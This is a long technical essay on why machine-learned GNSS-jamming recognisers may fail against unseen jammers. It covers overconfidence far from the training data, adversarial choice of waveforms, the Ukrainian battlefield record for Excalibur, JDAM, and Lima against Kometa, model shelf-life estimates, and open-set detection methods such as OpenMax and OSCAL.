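The 98 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the signal is one of the five known types. An analyst who thought there was an even chance that it was something else would have to halve the figure to 49 per cent.

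A different design can let a network abstain from answering. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image networks to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the test images became less like the training images. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because the correct answer in its training was always one of the classes. Rewarding abstention is one of several ways to flag unfamiliar inputs.

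### Confidence far from the data

Confidence can even rise as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common kind of network, built from an operation called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

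If every number in an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, the input eventually enters a region that extends without limit and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the rest keeps widening. If the score for chirp rises by 2 for each unit of α and the runner-up's by 1.5, the gap is about 5 when α is 10 and about 10 when α is 20. Between those two classes, softmax gives chirp a probability of 99.3 per cent when α is 10 and 99.995 per cent when α is 20. The proof covers almost any starting input, under a mild condition on the network.

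The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, and the same goes for greyscale spectrograms. Their experiments with ordinary pictures are more relevant to jamming. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence in its top answer of 99 per cent for new digits, 82 per cent for handwritten letters, 65 per cent for pictures of clothing and 46 per cent for random noise. A network trained on small photographs had an average confidence of 95 per cent for new photographs of the same kinds and 80 per cent for pictures of house numbers.

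In these examples, confidence was lower on unfamiliar pictures but still much too high, since every answer was wrong. The digit network was more confident about letters, which look most like digits, than about clothing or noise. A new jamming waveform is probably more like the letters than the noise, because it has to disturb the same band as known jammers and often comes from similar hardware.

Kang and colleagues found a more reassuring pattern across eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer. This was roughly the best answer a network could give without using the input, which for an ordinary classifier means the class frequencies in its training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer largely determined the output. The pattern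 had exceptions, including inputs deliberately constructed to cause errors, and the researchers could not yet predict when it would hold.

The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues proved what happens when someone scales a single input without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues measured the effects of changes such as added noise, rotation, or sketches in place of photographs. Confidence can therefore grow with an unfamiliar input, but this is not a general rule.

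However, a drift towards the constant answer may not be safe for a jamming monitor. Almost every recording in the first Fraunhofer highway set is clean. If a network trained on data like this followed the pattern, it would report a clean band with near certainty when it received a very strange signal.

Learning from examples does not have to produce either behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of them, the scores shrink toward zero and the network gives every class nearly equal probability.

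### Built-in structure carries over

The first premise, that training selects a model for its record on past examples, is incomplete, because many weight settings can fit the same recordings and training does not choose among them at random. Wilson calls a preference for some of these solutions over others a soft inductive bias. Suppose a program fits some data points that lie on a straight line, using a formula that allows powers of x up to the fifteenth. Countless wiggly curves also pass through the points, but if the program penalises higher powers more heavily, it chooses the straight line and continues it sensibly beyond the last point.

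The design of a jamming recogniser also favours some ways of generalising over others. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it may recognise a chirp in a part of the band where its training data had none. SPOC-Net could name unfamiliar mixtures because it scored each waveform separately.

This is a good objection to the idea that a model only knows its examples, but it does not guarantee that the model will be right about new cases. If the points bend after the last observation, the straight line will be wrong, and no one could have seen this from the earlier data. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) makes a similar point about deep networks, that a strong built-in bias should lead to poor performance on data that do not fit it.

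An engineer may have good reasons to expect the structure to hold for a new jammer, but those reasons must come from something other than the model's score on old recordings, such as physics. According to the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), models that incorporate general physical laws can generalise better beyond their training data.

### Models do work beyond their examples

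Another objection is that trained models do cope with inputs unlike their training data. For example, researchers trained the network in *JaGNet* only in the laboratory, then tested it on recordings from the 2024 Norwegian trial. The network reads a receiver's ordinary output, such as the strength of each satellite's signal, in ten-second windows. It detected jamming in 97.7 per cent of the windows in which the average satellite signal had dropped by at least 10 decibels, and in 65.4 per cent of those with a drop of 6 to 10 decibels. It raised no false alarms in 64 windows from before the jamming.

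The premise about guarantees still holds, because the developers could not have known from the laboratory results which models would succeed outside. A rival network, TSMixer, detected 99.8 per cent of jammed windows in the laboratory, practically the same as JaGNet. On the Norwegian recordings, it raised an alarm in 60.6 per cent of the windows without jamming. Clean satellite signals were stronger and more varied in the field than in the laboratory, and the two networks had learned different criteria for a clean signal. The divergence term in Ben-David's bound measures this kind of disagreement.

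Developers are right to address this with field tests, which extend the evidence to field conditions. But a field test cannot include a jammer that nobody has yet recorded.

### A new jammer may resemble old ones

The most disputable premise is that a new jammer's signals come from outside the training distribution. A new jammer may resemble old ones, because enemy engineers reuse parts and designs and every jammer has to get energy into the receiver's band. *JaGNet* tested how much such resemblance helps by leaving each of its three jammer types out of training in turn. The network still detected every window of three-tone jamming and of wideband frequency-modulated (FM) jamming when that type was left out, but only about 78 to 80 per cent of windows when single-tone jamming was left out. It also corrected the receiver's position less well for types it had not trained on.

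The network probably succeeded in these cases because it responds to the damage to satellite signals, which is similar across jammers. A receiver suppresses a single tone better than the other two types, so the tone may leave a fainter trace. The experiment gives more reason for optimism about detecting a new jammer than about identifying it, since the network mislabels the jammer even when it correctly raises an alarm.

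A learned system is therefore more likely to succeed against a new jammer that resembles those in its training data, but success is not guaranteed. A force could use how often new jammers had resembled earlier ones to make a reasonable prediction about the next, but it could not check that prediction until it had a recording of the new jammer's signal. Researchers also choose which known type to leave out of the training data, whereas an enemy may choose a waveform because it resembles nothing in that data.

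### From no guarantee to certain failure

The argument shows that a model has no guarantee of working on a new jammer and may be confidently wrong, but not that it must fail. In one experiment, JaGNet had no training examples of wideband FM jamming and still detected all of it. Official guidance sometimes treats a gap in the training data as proof of failure. In their chapter on operational risks, the National Academies write that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather "will not be accurate" in such conditions. It may well be inaccurate, but the gap alone does not prove it. The National Academies are more careful in their chapter on emerging technologies, where they write that existing theory cannot reliably predict how well a learned model will perform in new environments.

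Hand-written rules have no guarantee either. Engineers write them with known jammers in mind, and no theorem covers their performance against an unknown one. The commercial receiver in *JaGNet* had its own interference monitor, which runs in closed firmware, so outsiders cannot see how it works. In the laboratory it flagged every window of single-tone and three-tone jamming but only 4 to 7 per cent of the windows with wideband FM jamming. On the Norwegian recordings it flagged none of the jammed windows.

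The researchers got better results with a much simpler rule, which raised an alarm whenever the average satellite signal fell below a fixed level. They chose that level using only clean laboratory recordings. In Norway the rule caught 98.5 per cent of the windows with a drop of at least 10 decibels and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 34.1 per cent of those with a drop of 6 to 10 decibels, about half JaGNet's rate. The rule needs no examples of jamming because it measures the loss of satellite signal, whatever the jammer's waveform. It still assumes that an attack will weaken the satellite signals, so a spoofer that kept them at normal strength would not set it off.

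## When the enemy chooses what the model has not seen

An enemy who learned that a receiver raises the alarm only when satellite signals weaken would have good reason to build a spoofer that keeps signal strength normal. Rain, dirt and new antennas also change what a receiver records, but they expose its weak points only by chance, whereas an enemy looks for them.

Suppose a recogniser fails on 5 per cent of the waveforms that an ordinary transmitter can produce. If a factory swaps a component and accidentally creates a new waveform, the recogniser has about a 5 per cent chance of failing on it. But suppose enemy engineers capture a receiver and try 60 unrelated waveforms on it. The chance that the recogniser fails on at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, and the engineers will build a jammer that uses a waveform it failed on.

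A fix for an accidental change also tends to keep working. A model retrained on recordings from an icy antenna will probably work next winter, but an enemy who sees that a jamming waveform has stopped working can switch to another.

Jamming aimed at an army in a war zone can accidentally affect airliners too. Nobody chose the waveform to defeat an airliner's equipment, so an airline can treat the jamming much like bad weather. The army can't, because the enemy may have chosen the waveform to defeat the army's equipment.

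### The defender's average and the attacker's maximum

Game theory gives a compact way to write this down. Let ε_k(h) be the error rate of recogniser h against threat k, and π_k the share of past encounters that involved that threat. The defender has a set K of known threats and picks the recogniser with the lowest average error:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \sum_{k\in K}\pi_k\,\varepsilon_k(h)$$

The attacker has a set A of threats that they could build, and picks the one with the highest error against that recogniser:

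$$k^* = \arg\max_{k\in A}\varepsilon_k(h^*)$$

With some invented error rates, the two calculations pull in different directions:

| Recogniser | Steady tone (60% of encounters) | Chirp (30%) | Pulsed tone (10%) | Average error | Worst error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1% | 2% | 30% | 4.2% | 30% |
| Second | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 8% |

A developer who judges by average error picks the first recogniser. An enemy who finds this out will transmit only pulsed tones, raising the error rate to 30 per cent. The second recogniser makes slightly more errors in peacetime but far fewer against an enemy trying to beat it. Choosing the recogniser with the smallest worst-case error is called a minimax strategy.

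Minimax protects only against the waveforms in the table. The attacker's set A can include a waveform that the defender has never recorded, such as the staircase jammer from the previous section, so the defender has no error rate to enter for it. The second recogniser's worst error in the table is 8 per cent, but its error on an unrecorded waveform could be much higher.

Secrecy about the recogniser helps the defender. Suppose one recogniser misclassifies 2 per cent of chirps and 40 per cent of pulsed tones, and another does the reverse. An attacker who knows which one is on board can always choose the waveform that it misclassifies 40 per cent of the time. If the defender picks one by coin toss before each flight and keeps the result secret, the average error rate is 21 per cent whichever waveform the attacker uses.

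The attacker in these formulas is also better informed than most real ones. Most enemies cannot see a recogniser's error rate, so they have to capture equipment or watch what happens, though watching can be enough. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", comparing maps of Russian drone flights from before and after his unit set up a jamming system. He says the Russians had not expected to lose control of their drones, and afterwards the drones began to avoid the position.

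An attacker gains nothing from a wrong label if the receiver's filter still works. Power and hardware also cost money, and RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that a strong jammer is comparatively easy to locate and shell, and can disrupt satellite navigation for its own side. A more realistic attacker would weigh the harm a jammer does against its expense and these risks. Such an attacker will often choose a cheap variation on an existing jammer, which is easier for a learned system to handle than a completely new design.

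### Wartime reserve modes

Armed forces also limit what their opponents can record. A radar or jammer may have frequencies, sweep shapes or pulse patterns that its crew never transmits on exercises, because foreign aircraft, ships and satellites are listening. These withheld settings are called wartime reserve modes. *JP 3-13.1*, a US joint doctrine publication on electronic warfare, was the official source for the term.

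The jamming modes most likely to be missing from a learned system's training data are the ones the enemy expects to do the most damage. Collecting for longer in peacetime adds examples of the modes used in exercises but none of those held in reserve, so a training set can grow tenfold without representing the signals of the first day of a war any better. An enemy could even transmit a few distinctive signals in peacetime that they do not intend to use later.

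Keeping a mode in reserve has become easier. Older jammers often needed new hardware to produce a new signal. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) describes how forces can program a software-defined radio for a wide range of jamming tasks and use algorithms to mass-produce signals tailored to particular targets. It also suggests that armies may have to practise some techniques in synthetic environments to avoid showing an adversary what they can do.

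A crew that has used a jamming mode only in a simulator has less practice with it, and nobody knows for sure that it works on the enemy's real receivers. The first use also reveals the mode to anyone recording the signal, so a commander has to decide which battle justifies using it.

Watling and Sylvia note that some communications systems switch to a different mode, or stop imitating another system, when jamming denies them their usual mode. An opponent can therefore jam them to expose behaviour that ordinary listening would miss. This works best against automatic fallbacks, because a mode that needs a commander's permission can stay off despite the jamming.

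### What thirty successes are worth

Suppose testers run a recogniser against 30 jammers that its developers kept out of the training data, and it copes with all 30. If its true failure rate on such jammers is p, the probability of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time is:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

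Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 30 trials, the limit is about 10 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the 30 jammers and the next one are independent draws from the same pool. Even without an enemy, the draws may not be independent. If the 30 jammers are five designs with six minor variants each, and the variants of a design all succeed or fail together, the test contains five independent trials and the upper limit rises to 45 per cent.

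Reserve modes undermine the other half of the assumption, because testers cannot set aside a signal for testing if the enemy has kept it from being recorded.

The upper limit would be a poor guide even if the enemy had no reserve modes and drew candidates from the same pool as the testers. It bounds the average failure rate across the pool, but an enemy needs only one jammer that works. If the true failure rate is at the upper limit of 9.5 per cent, an enemy who tries 30 candidates on a captured receiver has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that defeats it.

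Larger tests don't remove this problem. After 3,000 clean trials the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but at that rate an enemy who also runs 3,000 trials has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. The larger test makes the enemy's search a hundred times longer. That is some protection if each trial needs a flight over a test range, but much less if software can generate candidate signals and test them on a captured receiver overnight.

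Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling. They might start from the waveform that came closest to fooling the recogniser, vary it slightly, keep the version the recogniser handles worst, and repeat. The worst case is at least as bad as any failure they find, and the developers can fix that failure. If the search finds nothing, an enemy with a better method or more time may still find a failure.

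### How fast Excalibur shells lost their accuracy

Some measurements of how quickly an enemy finds such a weakness come from the war in Ukraine. The most cited case is Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. In flight, the shell steers by inertial navigation, which tracks its position by adding up measured movements, and uses GPS to correct the accumulated errors. Russian jamming interfered with these corrections.

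In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a US House subcommittee that 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and only 6 per cent after six weeks. His footnote credits the figures to Jack Watling. Watling and Sylvia give the same percentages, but they date the 6 per cent to August 2023 and do not mention six weeks.

The other main source is a confidential Ukrainian military study that the public knows only through journalists. The New York Times, in an article reprinted in The Japan Times, says it saw one of two Ukrainian reports on guided weapons and was told about the other. Kyiv Post repeats the New York Times figures. The study covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August.

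These figures seem inconsistent with a collapse in six weeks. Ukraine was firing the shells by December 2022 at the latest, so a fall to 6 per cent within six weeks of first use should have happened by mid-January, when the study still found 55 per cent. The collapse may have been that fast on one stretch of the front, but the figures better support a decline over about seven months for the war as a whole.

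The August figure is also uncertain. The Washington Post, whose article the Sun Journal reprinted, reported that crews fired far fewer shells later in the study and that observers did not see many of them land. If observers saw, say, 50 shells land in August and three of them hit, the true rate could be from about 1 to 17 per cent. That is still far below 55 per cent, unless the unobserved shells hit much more often than the observed ones.

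According to Kyiv Post, the cost of a successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August. But the fall in the success rate from 55 to 6 per cent should have raised it about ninefold if the price of a shell stayed the same.

Jamming was probably not the only cause of the misses. Watling and Sylvia attribute most of the early ones to wrong coordinates from the people calling for fire. Kyiv Post adds that crews could have contributed by entering the wrong target elevation or skipping the time-consuming programming. Other guided shells also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and the Post could not establish why.

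### JDAM bombs and the weapons that held up

Ukraine first used JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. Even so, for much of the year more than 60 per cent of the bombs hit their targets.

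According to published specifications, a JDAM should land within 30 metres of its target on inertial guidance alone. Kyiv Post notes that this figure assumes an accurate starting position from the aircraft's own GPS and a flight of no more than 100 seconds. A user might easily overlook these conditions. It was also unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets could pass on everything the bomb's receiver needed.

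Other weapons held up better. Ukrainian assessments from before May 2024 put the hit rate of the GBU-39, a small American bomb that Ukraine received in November 2023, at nearly 90 per cent. Jamming had less effect on Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, because it uses GPS but also compares the terrain below with a stored map. Even so, Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were then working to become much less effective within a year.

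Excalibur and JDAM follow guidance rules that engineers wrote by hand, not learned ones. Their decline is still evidence of how quickly an enemy can exploit a fixed assumption, in this case that a weapon will have GPS for most of its flight. It happened even though, as a senior US defence official told the Post, the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some guided munitions. A learned recogniser might be in a worse position, because its developers may not know which signals it will fail on.

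### Lima against Kometa

The contest over Kyiv has gone through more rounds. Ukraine is badly short of conventional air defences and relies on electronic warfare to compensate, according to Ilie's *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* (2026). One of its main tools is Lima, a network of transmitters on masts in open fields. In the game above, Lima is the attacker, and the navigation receiver on a Russian drone, bomb or missile is the defender.

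In Shulman (2026), *Як «Ліма» збиває ракети з курсу*, an officer who runs Lima's technical side explains that its signal has three components. One drowns out the satellite signals, one feeds the receiver false coordinates, and the third, in use since 2023, prevents or delays the receiver's recovery after it leaves the jammed area. The weapon then has to rely on inertial navigation, whose errors grow with time.

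Russia counters jamming with Kometa, a navigation module with a controlled reception pattern antenna. An antenna of this kind with N elements can generally block jamming from up to N − 1 directions at once, so four elements can cope with three well-separated jammers. The design therefore assumes a maximum number of jammers, which an attacker can exceed by adding transmitters.

Russia has kept raising the number of antenna elements. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) dates the switch from four to eight elements on glide bombs to March 2024 or earlier, and the first sighting of 12 elements to April 2025. Mass production of a 16-element version followed. In September 2026, Mukhina's *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) reported that 20-element antennas were due on Russian drones that month. By 9 October, investigators had found 32-element antennas on Shahed attack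 drones sent against Kyiv, according to UNN's *рф оснастила "Шахеды", которыми атакует Киев, новыми 32-элементными антеннами* (2026).

Going from 16 elements to 32 roughly doubles the number of directions an antenna can block. That fits the estimate by officials and experts, cited in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026), that Ukraine now needs about twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. The upgrade is also large in scale. *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 Kometa modules.

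Ukraine has changed Lima in turn. NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the operators and the manufacturer study debris from fallen weapons. Their work led to a version called Lima Quant, meant to defeat the newer antennas. Commanders who operate Lima say it suppresses between 70 and 95 per cent of radio-guided drones in its sector. That figure covers only drones that depend on a radio link, so it is not a success rate against Kometa.

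Satellite images give a more independent measure for glide bombs near the front. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua counted 704 craters in an image from June 2025. Of these, 285 lay outside open fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected from random bombing. The ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 on another part of the front between May and July 2026. The journalists attribute the improvement to better antennas.

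They also found a slight decline in accuracy from May to July, possibly because Ukrainian jamming was catching up. They did not know where the Russians had aimed, and the two areas may have differed in other ways, so the ratios are a rough guide, though their direction agrees with the history of the antennas. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the analyst Thomas Withington says in Laichter and Moroziuk's article.

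On 2 December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote that Kyiv now has one layer of jamming against Shaheds that use satellite navigation and another against those under radio control. Russia therefore attacks the city with drones that depend on neither, he said, and they strike practically "at random". UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes his post. Attacks on the capital that day killed at least nine people. Better jamming had made the drones less precise but had not stopped them.

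Kometa adjusts to the interference it receives by rules that engineers wrote, so it is not a learned system in the sense used here. NV says that Lima Quant uses proprietary algorithms, but does not indicate that anyone fitted them to recorded examples. NV also says that people examined the debris and worked out what to change.

### Drones that steer by learned guidance

UNITED24 Media does not say how the autonomous Shaheds navigate. "Autonomous" could mean inertial navigation alone, matching the ground against stored images, or a neural network that picks out targets in camera images. Strikes "at random" suggest a drone with an inaccurate position estimate more than one that has recognised a target, but the phrase is not conclusive. Beskrestnov's account therefore does not document either a success or a failure of learned guidance.

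Neural networks steer some drones in this war over the last stretch of flight. The figures above all come from weapons with hand-written guidance, so applying their timescales to learned guidance is an inference. To judge how long a network stays effective, we would want a series like Excalibur's that gives one version's hit rate before and after the other side changed its camouflage or decoys.

Learned guidance may fail faster. A drone that crashes without exploding may leave its network in enemy hands, and engineers could extract it and test thousands of paint patterns against it in simulation. They would be in the same position as the enemy with the captured receiver, except that each trial would take only a little computing time.

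But an army has to put a new camouflage pattern on real vehicles, repainting its trucks or hanging netting over them one at a time, whereas a jammer's operator can load a new waveform as software. A pattern that works in simulation may also fail in mud or evening light. Finding out which of these effects matters more would take evidence other than jamming data.

### How long a model stays useful

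A force that cannot know what the enemy will do next might still estimate how quickly its models become outdated. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) propose measuring a "data decay rate". They worked with two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malicious software. They divide a dataset into segments, use tests on the segments to estimate how quickly old data lose their value, and from that estimate a shelf life, the time until the model needs complete retraining.

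For a jamming recogniser, engineers could sort their recordings by month, train a model on January's and test it on every later month. Suppose it scores 96 per cent on fresh January recordings and loses two percentage points with each month that passes. If A₀ is the starting accuracy, r the decay rate and A_min the lowest accuracy that the force will accept, the shelf life is:

$$L = \frac{A_0 - A_{\min}}{r}$$

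With a minimum of 84 per cent, the model lasts (96 − 84)/2 = 6 months. Real decay may not be linear, so the engineers should repeat the exercise from several starting months.

Steier and colleagues also recommend standard statistical checks for shift, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares two sets of measurements by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

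F(x) is the share of measurements at or below x. If 80 per cent of last year's chirps swept 40 MHz or less, but only 50 per cent of this month's did, D is at least 0.3. The test takes little work to run because it needs no labels, but it relies on new recordings, so it can only confirm a shift that has already begun.

The study points out that when data lose their value quickly, there is also less to train on, which limits how good the model can be. A force that discards recordings after three months may have thousands of common chirps left but no examples of a rare jammer.

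A decay rate measures the pace of change in the period that supplied the data. The rate for malicious software already reflects some enemy effort, because the software's makers keep trying to get past detectors. But it averages over many makers, most of whom had no interest in any one force's model. An enemy has no reason to work against a model until it is in service, so deploying it can change the pace.

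Patt's testimony gives an idea of how short the resulting life could be. Radios in Ukraine last about three months before they need reprogramming or replacement, and new weapons stay at their best for about two weeks. Patt credits these figures to Watling as well, so they are not independent of the Excalibur numbers. Suppose that a countermeasure to the recogniser above is equally likely to arrive in any week, and takes three months on average. The model's expected life is then:

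$$\tau\left(1-e^{-L/\tau}\right) = 3\left(1-e^{-2}\right) \approx 2.6 \text{ months}$$

Here τ is the average wait for a countermeasure and L is the six-month shelf life. The model has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting six months.

Even this timing is optimistic. An enemy with a countermeasure ready can save it for the morning of an offensive, when a failure would hurt the defender most. Until then, the monthly tests would show the same decline of two points a month, and the engineers would have no reason to doubt their estimate of six months.

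## Noticing that a signal is unfamiliar

A force may get its first chance to learn of a jamming mode that the enemy has kept in reserve when a receiver picks it up. A closed-set classifier will probably assign the signal to one of the classes it was trained on. Open-set recognition is a harder task, in which the model must name the known classes correctly and label anything else "unknown".

### What counts as unfamiliar

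Suppose the training recordings cover K known classes, and a share π of the signals in use belongs to unseen types. The receiver then meets a mixture:

$$P_{\text{use}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{known}}(x) + \pi\,P_{\text{unseen}}(x)$$

For each signal, the model must return one of the K labels or an extra label, K + 1, for "unknown". It does not have to sort unseen signals into types.

Anomaly detection is a simpler task, in which a model learns what normal data look like and flags departures from them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats it as the case where K is 1. A detector trained only on clean satellite recordings might flag the staircase jammer described earlier, but it would also flag an everyday chirp, so an alarm would not mean that the jammer was new. Heublein and colleagues tested 29 outlier-detection methods of this general kind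 on interference data from low-cost GNSS receivers.

Unfamiliarity also differs from ordinary uncertainty between known classes. A faint recording might be a chirp or a pulsed tone, and softmax may split its probability evenly between the two. A clearer recording would show which it was. The staircase jammer got a 98 per cent score for "chirp" although it belongs to no known class, and a clearer recording might only raise that score.

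### Scores for familiarity

Most open-set methods calculate a number that should be high for familiar signals and low for unfamiliar ones. The receiver accepts the classifier's label if the number reaches a threshold and reports "unknown" otherwise.

The simplest choice is the highest softmax probability. Another is the highest raw score, taken before softmax discards the overall level of the scores. A third, called energy, combines all the raw scores z_k:

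$$E(x) = T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

T is a constant that the designers choose, often 1. In the form given here, a higher score means a more familiar signal. The table shows the three scores, calculated from invented outputs for three signals.

| Signal | Raw scores (tone, multitone, chirp, pulsed, noise) | Highest softmax | Highest raw score | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear chirp | 8.2, 5.0, 12.0, 6.0, 4.0 | 97% | 12.0 | 12.03 |
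| Faint signal, chirp or pulsed tone | 1.0, 1.0, 7.0, 7.0, 1.0 | 50% | 7.0 | 7.70 |
| Staircase jammer | 2.1, 0.3, 6.4, 1.0, 0.2 | 98% | 6.4 | 6.42 |

A softmax threshold of 90 per cent wrongly rejects the faint but familiar signal and wrongly accepts the staircase. A threshold of 6.7 on the highest raw score handles all three signals correctly. Energy stays close to the highest raw score unless several classes score almost equally, so energy and the highest raw score often perform alike.

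Distance methods use the network's internal description of a signal, which is the list of numbers that its later layers pass to the final scoring step. Engineers store these lists for the training recordings. When a new signal arrives, software measures how far its list is from, say, the tenth nearest stored one, and labels the signal "unknown" if the distance is large. This can catch a signal that gets a high score even though it is unlike any training example. The method fails if training taught the network to ignore the detail that matters. A network trained only to tell slopes from horizontal lines may produce nearly the same numbers for a staircase and a smooth slope.

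OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, uses distances to adjust class scores. For each known class, it averages the outputs for correctly classified training examples and measures each one's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new signal, the curve gives the probability w that a real member of the class would lie closer to the average than the new signal does. In its simplest form, the method moves a fraction w of the top class's score to a new class called "unknown", then applies softmax to all the classes.

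Suppose the staircase lies farther from the average chirp than 90 per cent of the distances the curve predicts, so w is 0.9. Its chirp score drops from 6.4 to 0.64, and "unknown" gets the other 5.76. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 95 per cent. If w were 0.3, the chirp score would drop only to 4.48, and "chirp" would still be by far the most probable class.

### Setting a threshold without an example

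Engineers can calibrate the threshold only on signals they have recorded. They commonly take 1,000 held-out recordings of known types, sort them by score, and set the threshold just above the lowest 50, so that about 95 per cent of known signals will pass. They cannot determine from this how many signals of an unseen type will also pass.

Developers who lack examples of unknown signals can generate artificial ones. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with drone radio signals in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*. They trained one network to generate artificial signals, ran these through their classifier, and kept the ones it misclassified. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer, using the artificial signals as examples of the unknown. With 25 types of drone, accuracy was 95.12 per cent in the closed-set test and 96.08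 per cent in the open-set test. However, the generator learned from recordings of real drones, so its artificial signals may be very different from those of a device an enemy builds.

A threshold can also stop working when the equipment changes. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that recognise individual transmitters by small hardware flaws. Moving to another receiver lowered the scores of registered transmitters, so the old threshold could reject them. Careless retraining for the new receiver could make unregistered transmitters look more like registered ones, so the system could accept them.

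Their remedy requires a few milliseconds of signal from each registered transmitter at the new receiver. In a test on Wi-Fi recordings, the system accepted 4.7 per cent of unregistered transmitters when set to accept 90 per cent of registered ones. A force could do something similar by playing known jamming signals into each new antenna and receiver before use.

### Two measures of success

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score s ranks known signals above unseen ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known signal scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting half:

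$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{known}})>s(x_{\text{unseen}})\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(s(x_{\text{known}})=s(x_{\text{unseen}})\big)$$

A perfect score gets 100 per cent and a coin toss gets 50.

FPR95 is the share of unseen signals that the system accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of known ones, so lower is better. AUROC averages over all thresholds and can be good even when FPR95 is very poor. A receiver in the field has to run at one threshold, so FPR95 is closer to what its user would experience.

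### Eleven radio modulations

In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding comparison using 11 types of modulation, the methods by which radios encode information in a wave. For example, QPSK switches the wave among four phases, 8PSK switches it among eight, and QAM varies both phase and strength. Each recording had 128 samples, and the signal was at least as strong as the noise.

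The researchers held out some signal types from training, model selection and threshold setting, and used them only in the final test. They did this four times, adding one type to the held-out group each time. They tested their method, OSCAL, against 18 baselines: four standard scores, three general open-set methods, three networks designed for modulation, and eight systems that describe the signal in a text prompt to a language model. The table compares OSCAL with the highest raw score, in per cent.

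| Held-out types | Raw score: AUROC | Raw score: FPR95 | OSCAL: AUROC | OSCAL: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-QAM and 64-QAM | 90.6 | 47.7 | 90.5 | 55.5 |
| The same plus 8PSK | 80.4 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| The same plus QPSK | 59.6 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 41.5 |
| The same plus double-sideband AM | 74.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 90.0 |

The highest raw score separated known from unseen signals well on the first split but little better than chance on the third. The classifiers named known types with 97.0 per cent accuracy on the first split and 97.9 per cent on the third, so a developer who had only known signals to test on would have had no sign that the third split's classifier could barely detect new ones.

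OSCAL was steadier across the four splits, but it still accepted between 42 and 90 per cent of unseen signals. A specialised network had the lowest rate of any method on any split, 30.8 per cent on the last split, but it accepted 91.7 per cent on the second.

OSCAL gives a small language model the radio signal as 40 numerical tokens, along with a list of candidate types and the option "unknown". Each known signal appears twice in training, each time with half of the known types on the list. The correct answer is the signal's type if it is listed and "unknown" if it isn't, so known signals can be used to train the model to reject unfamiliar ones.

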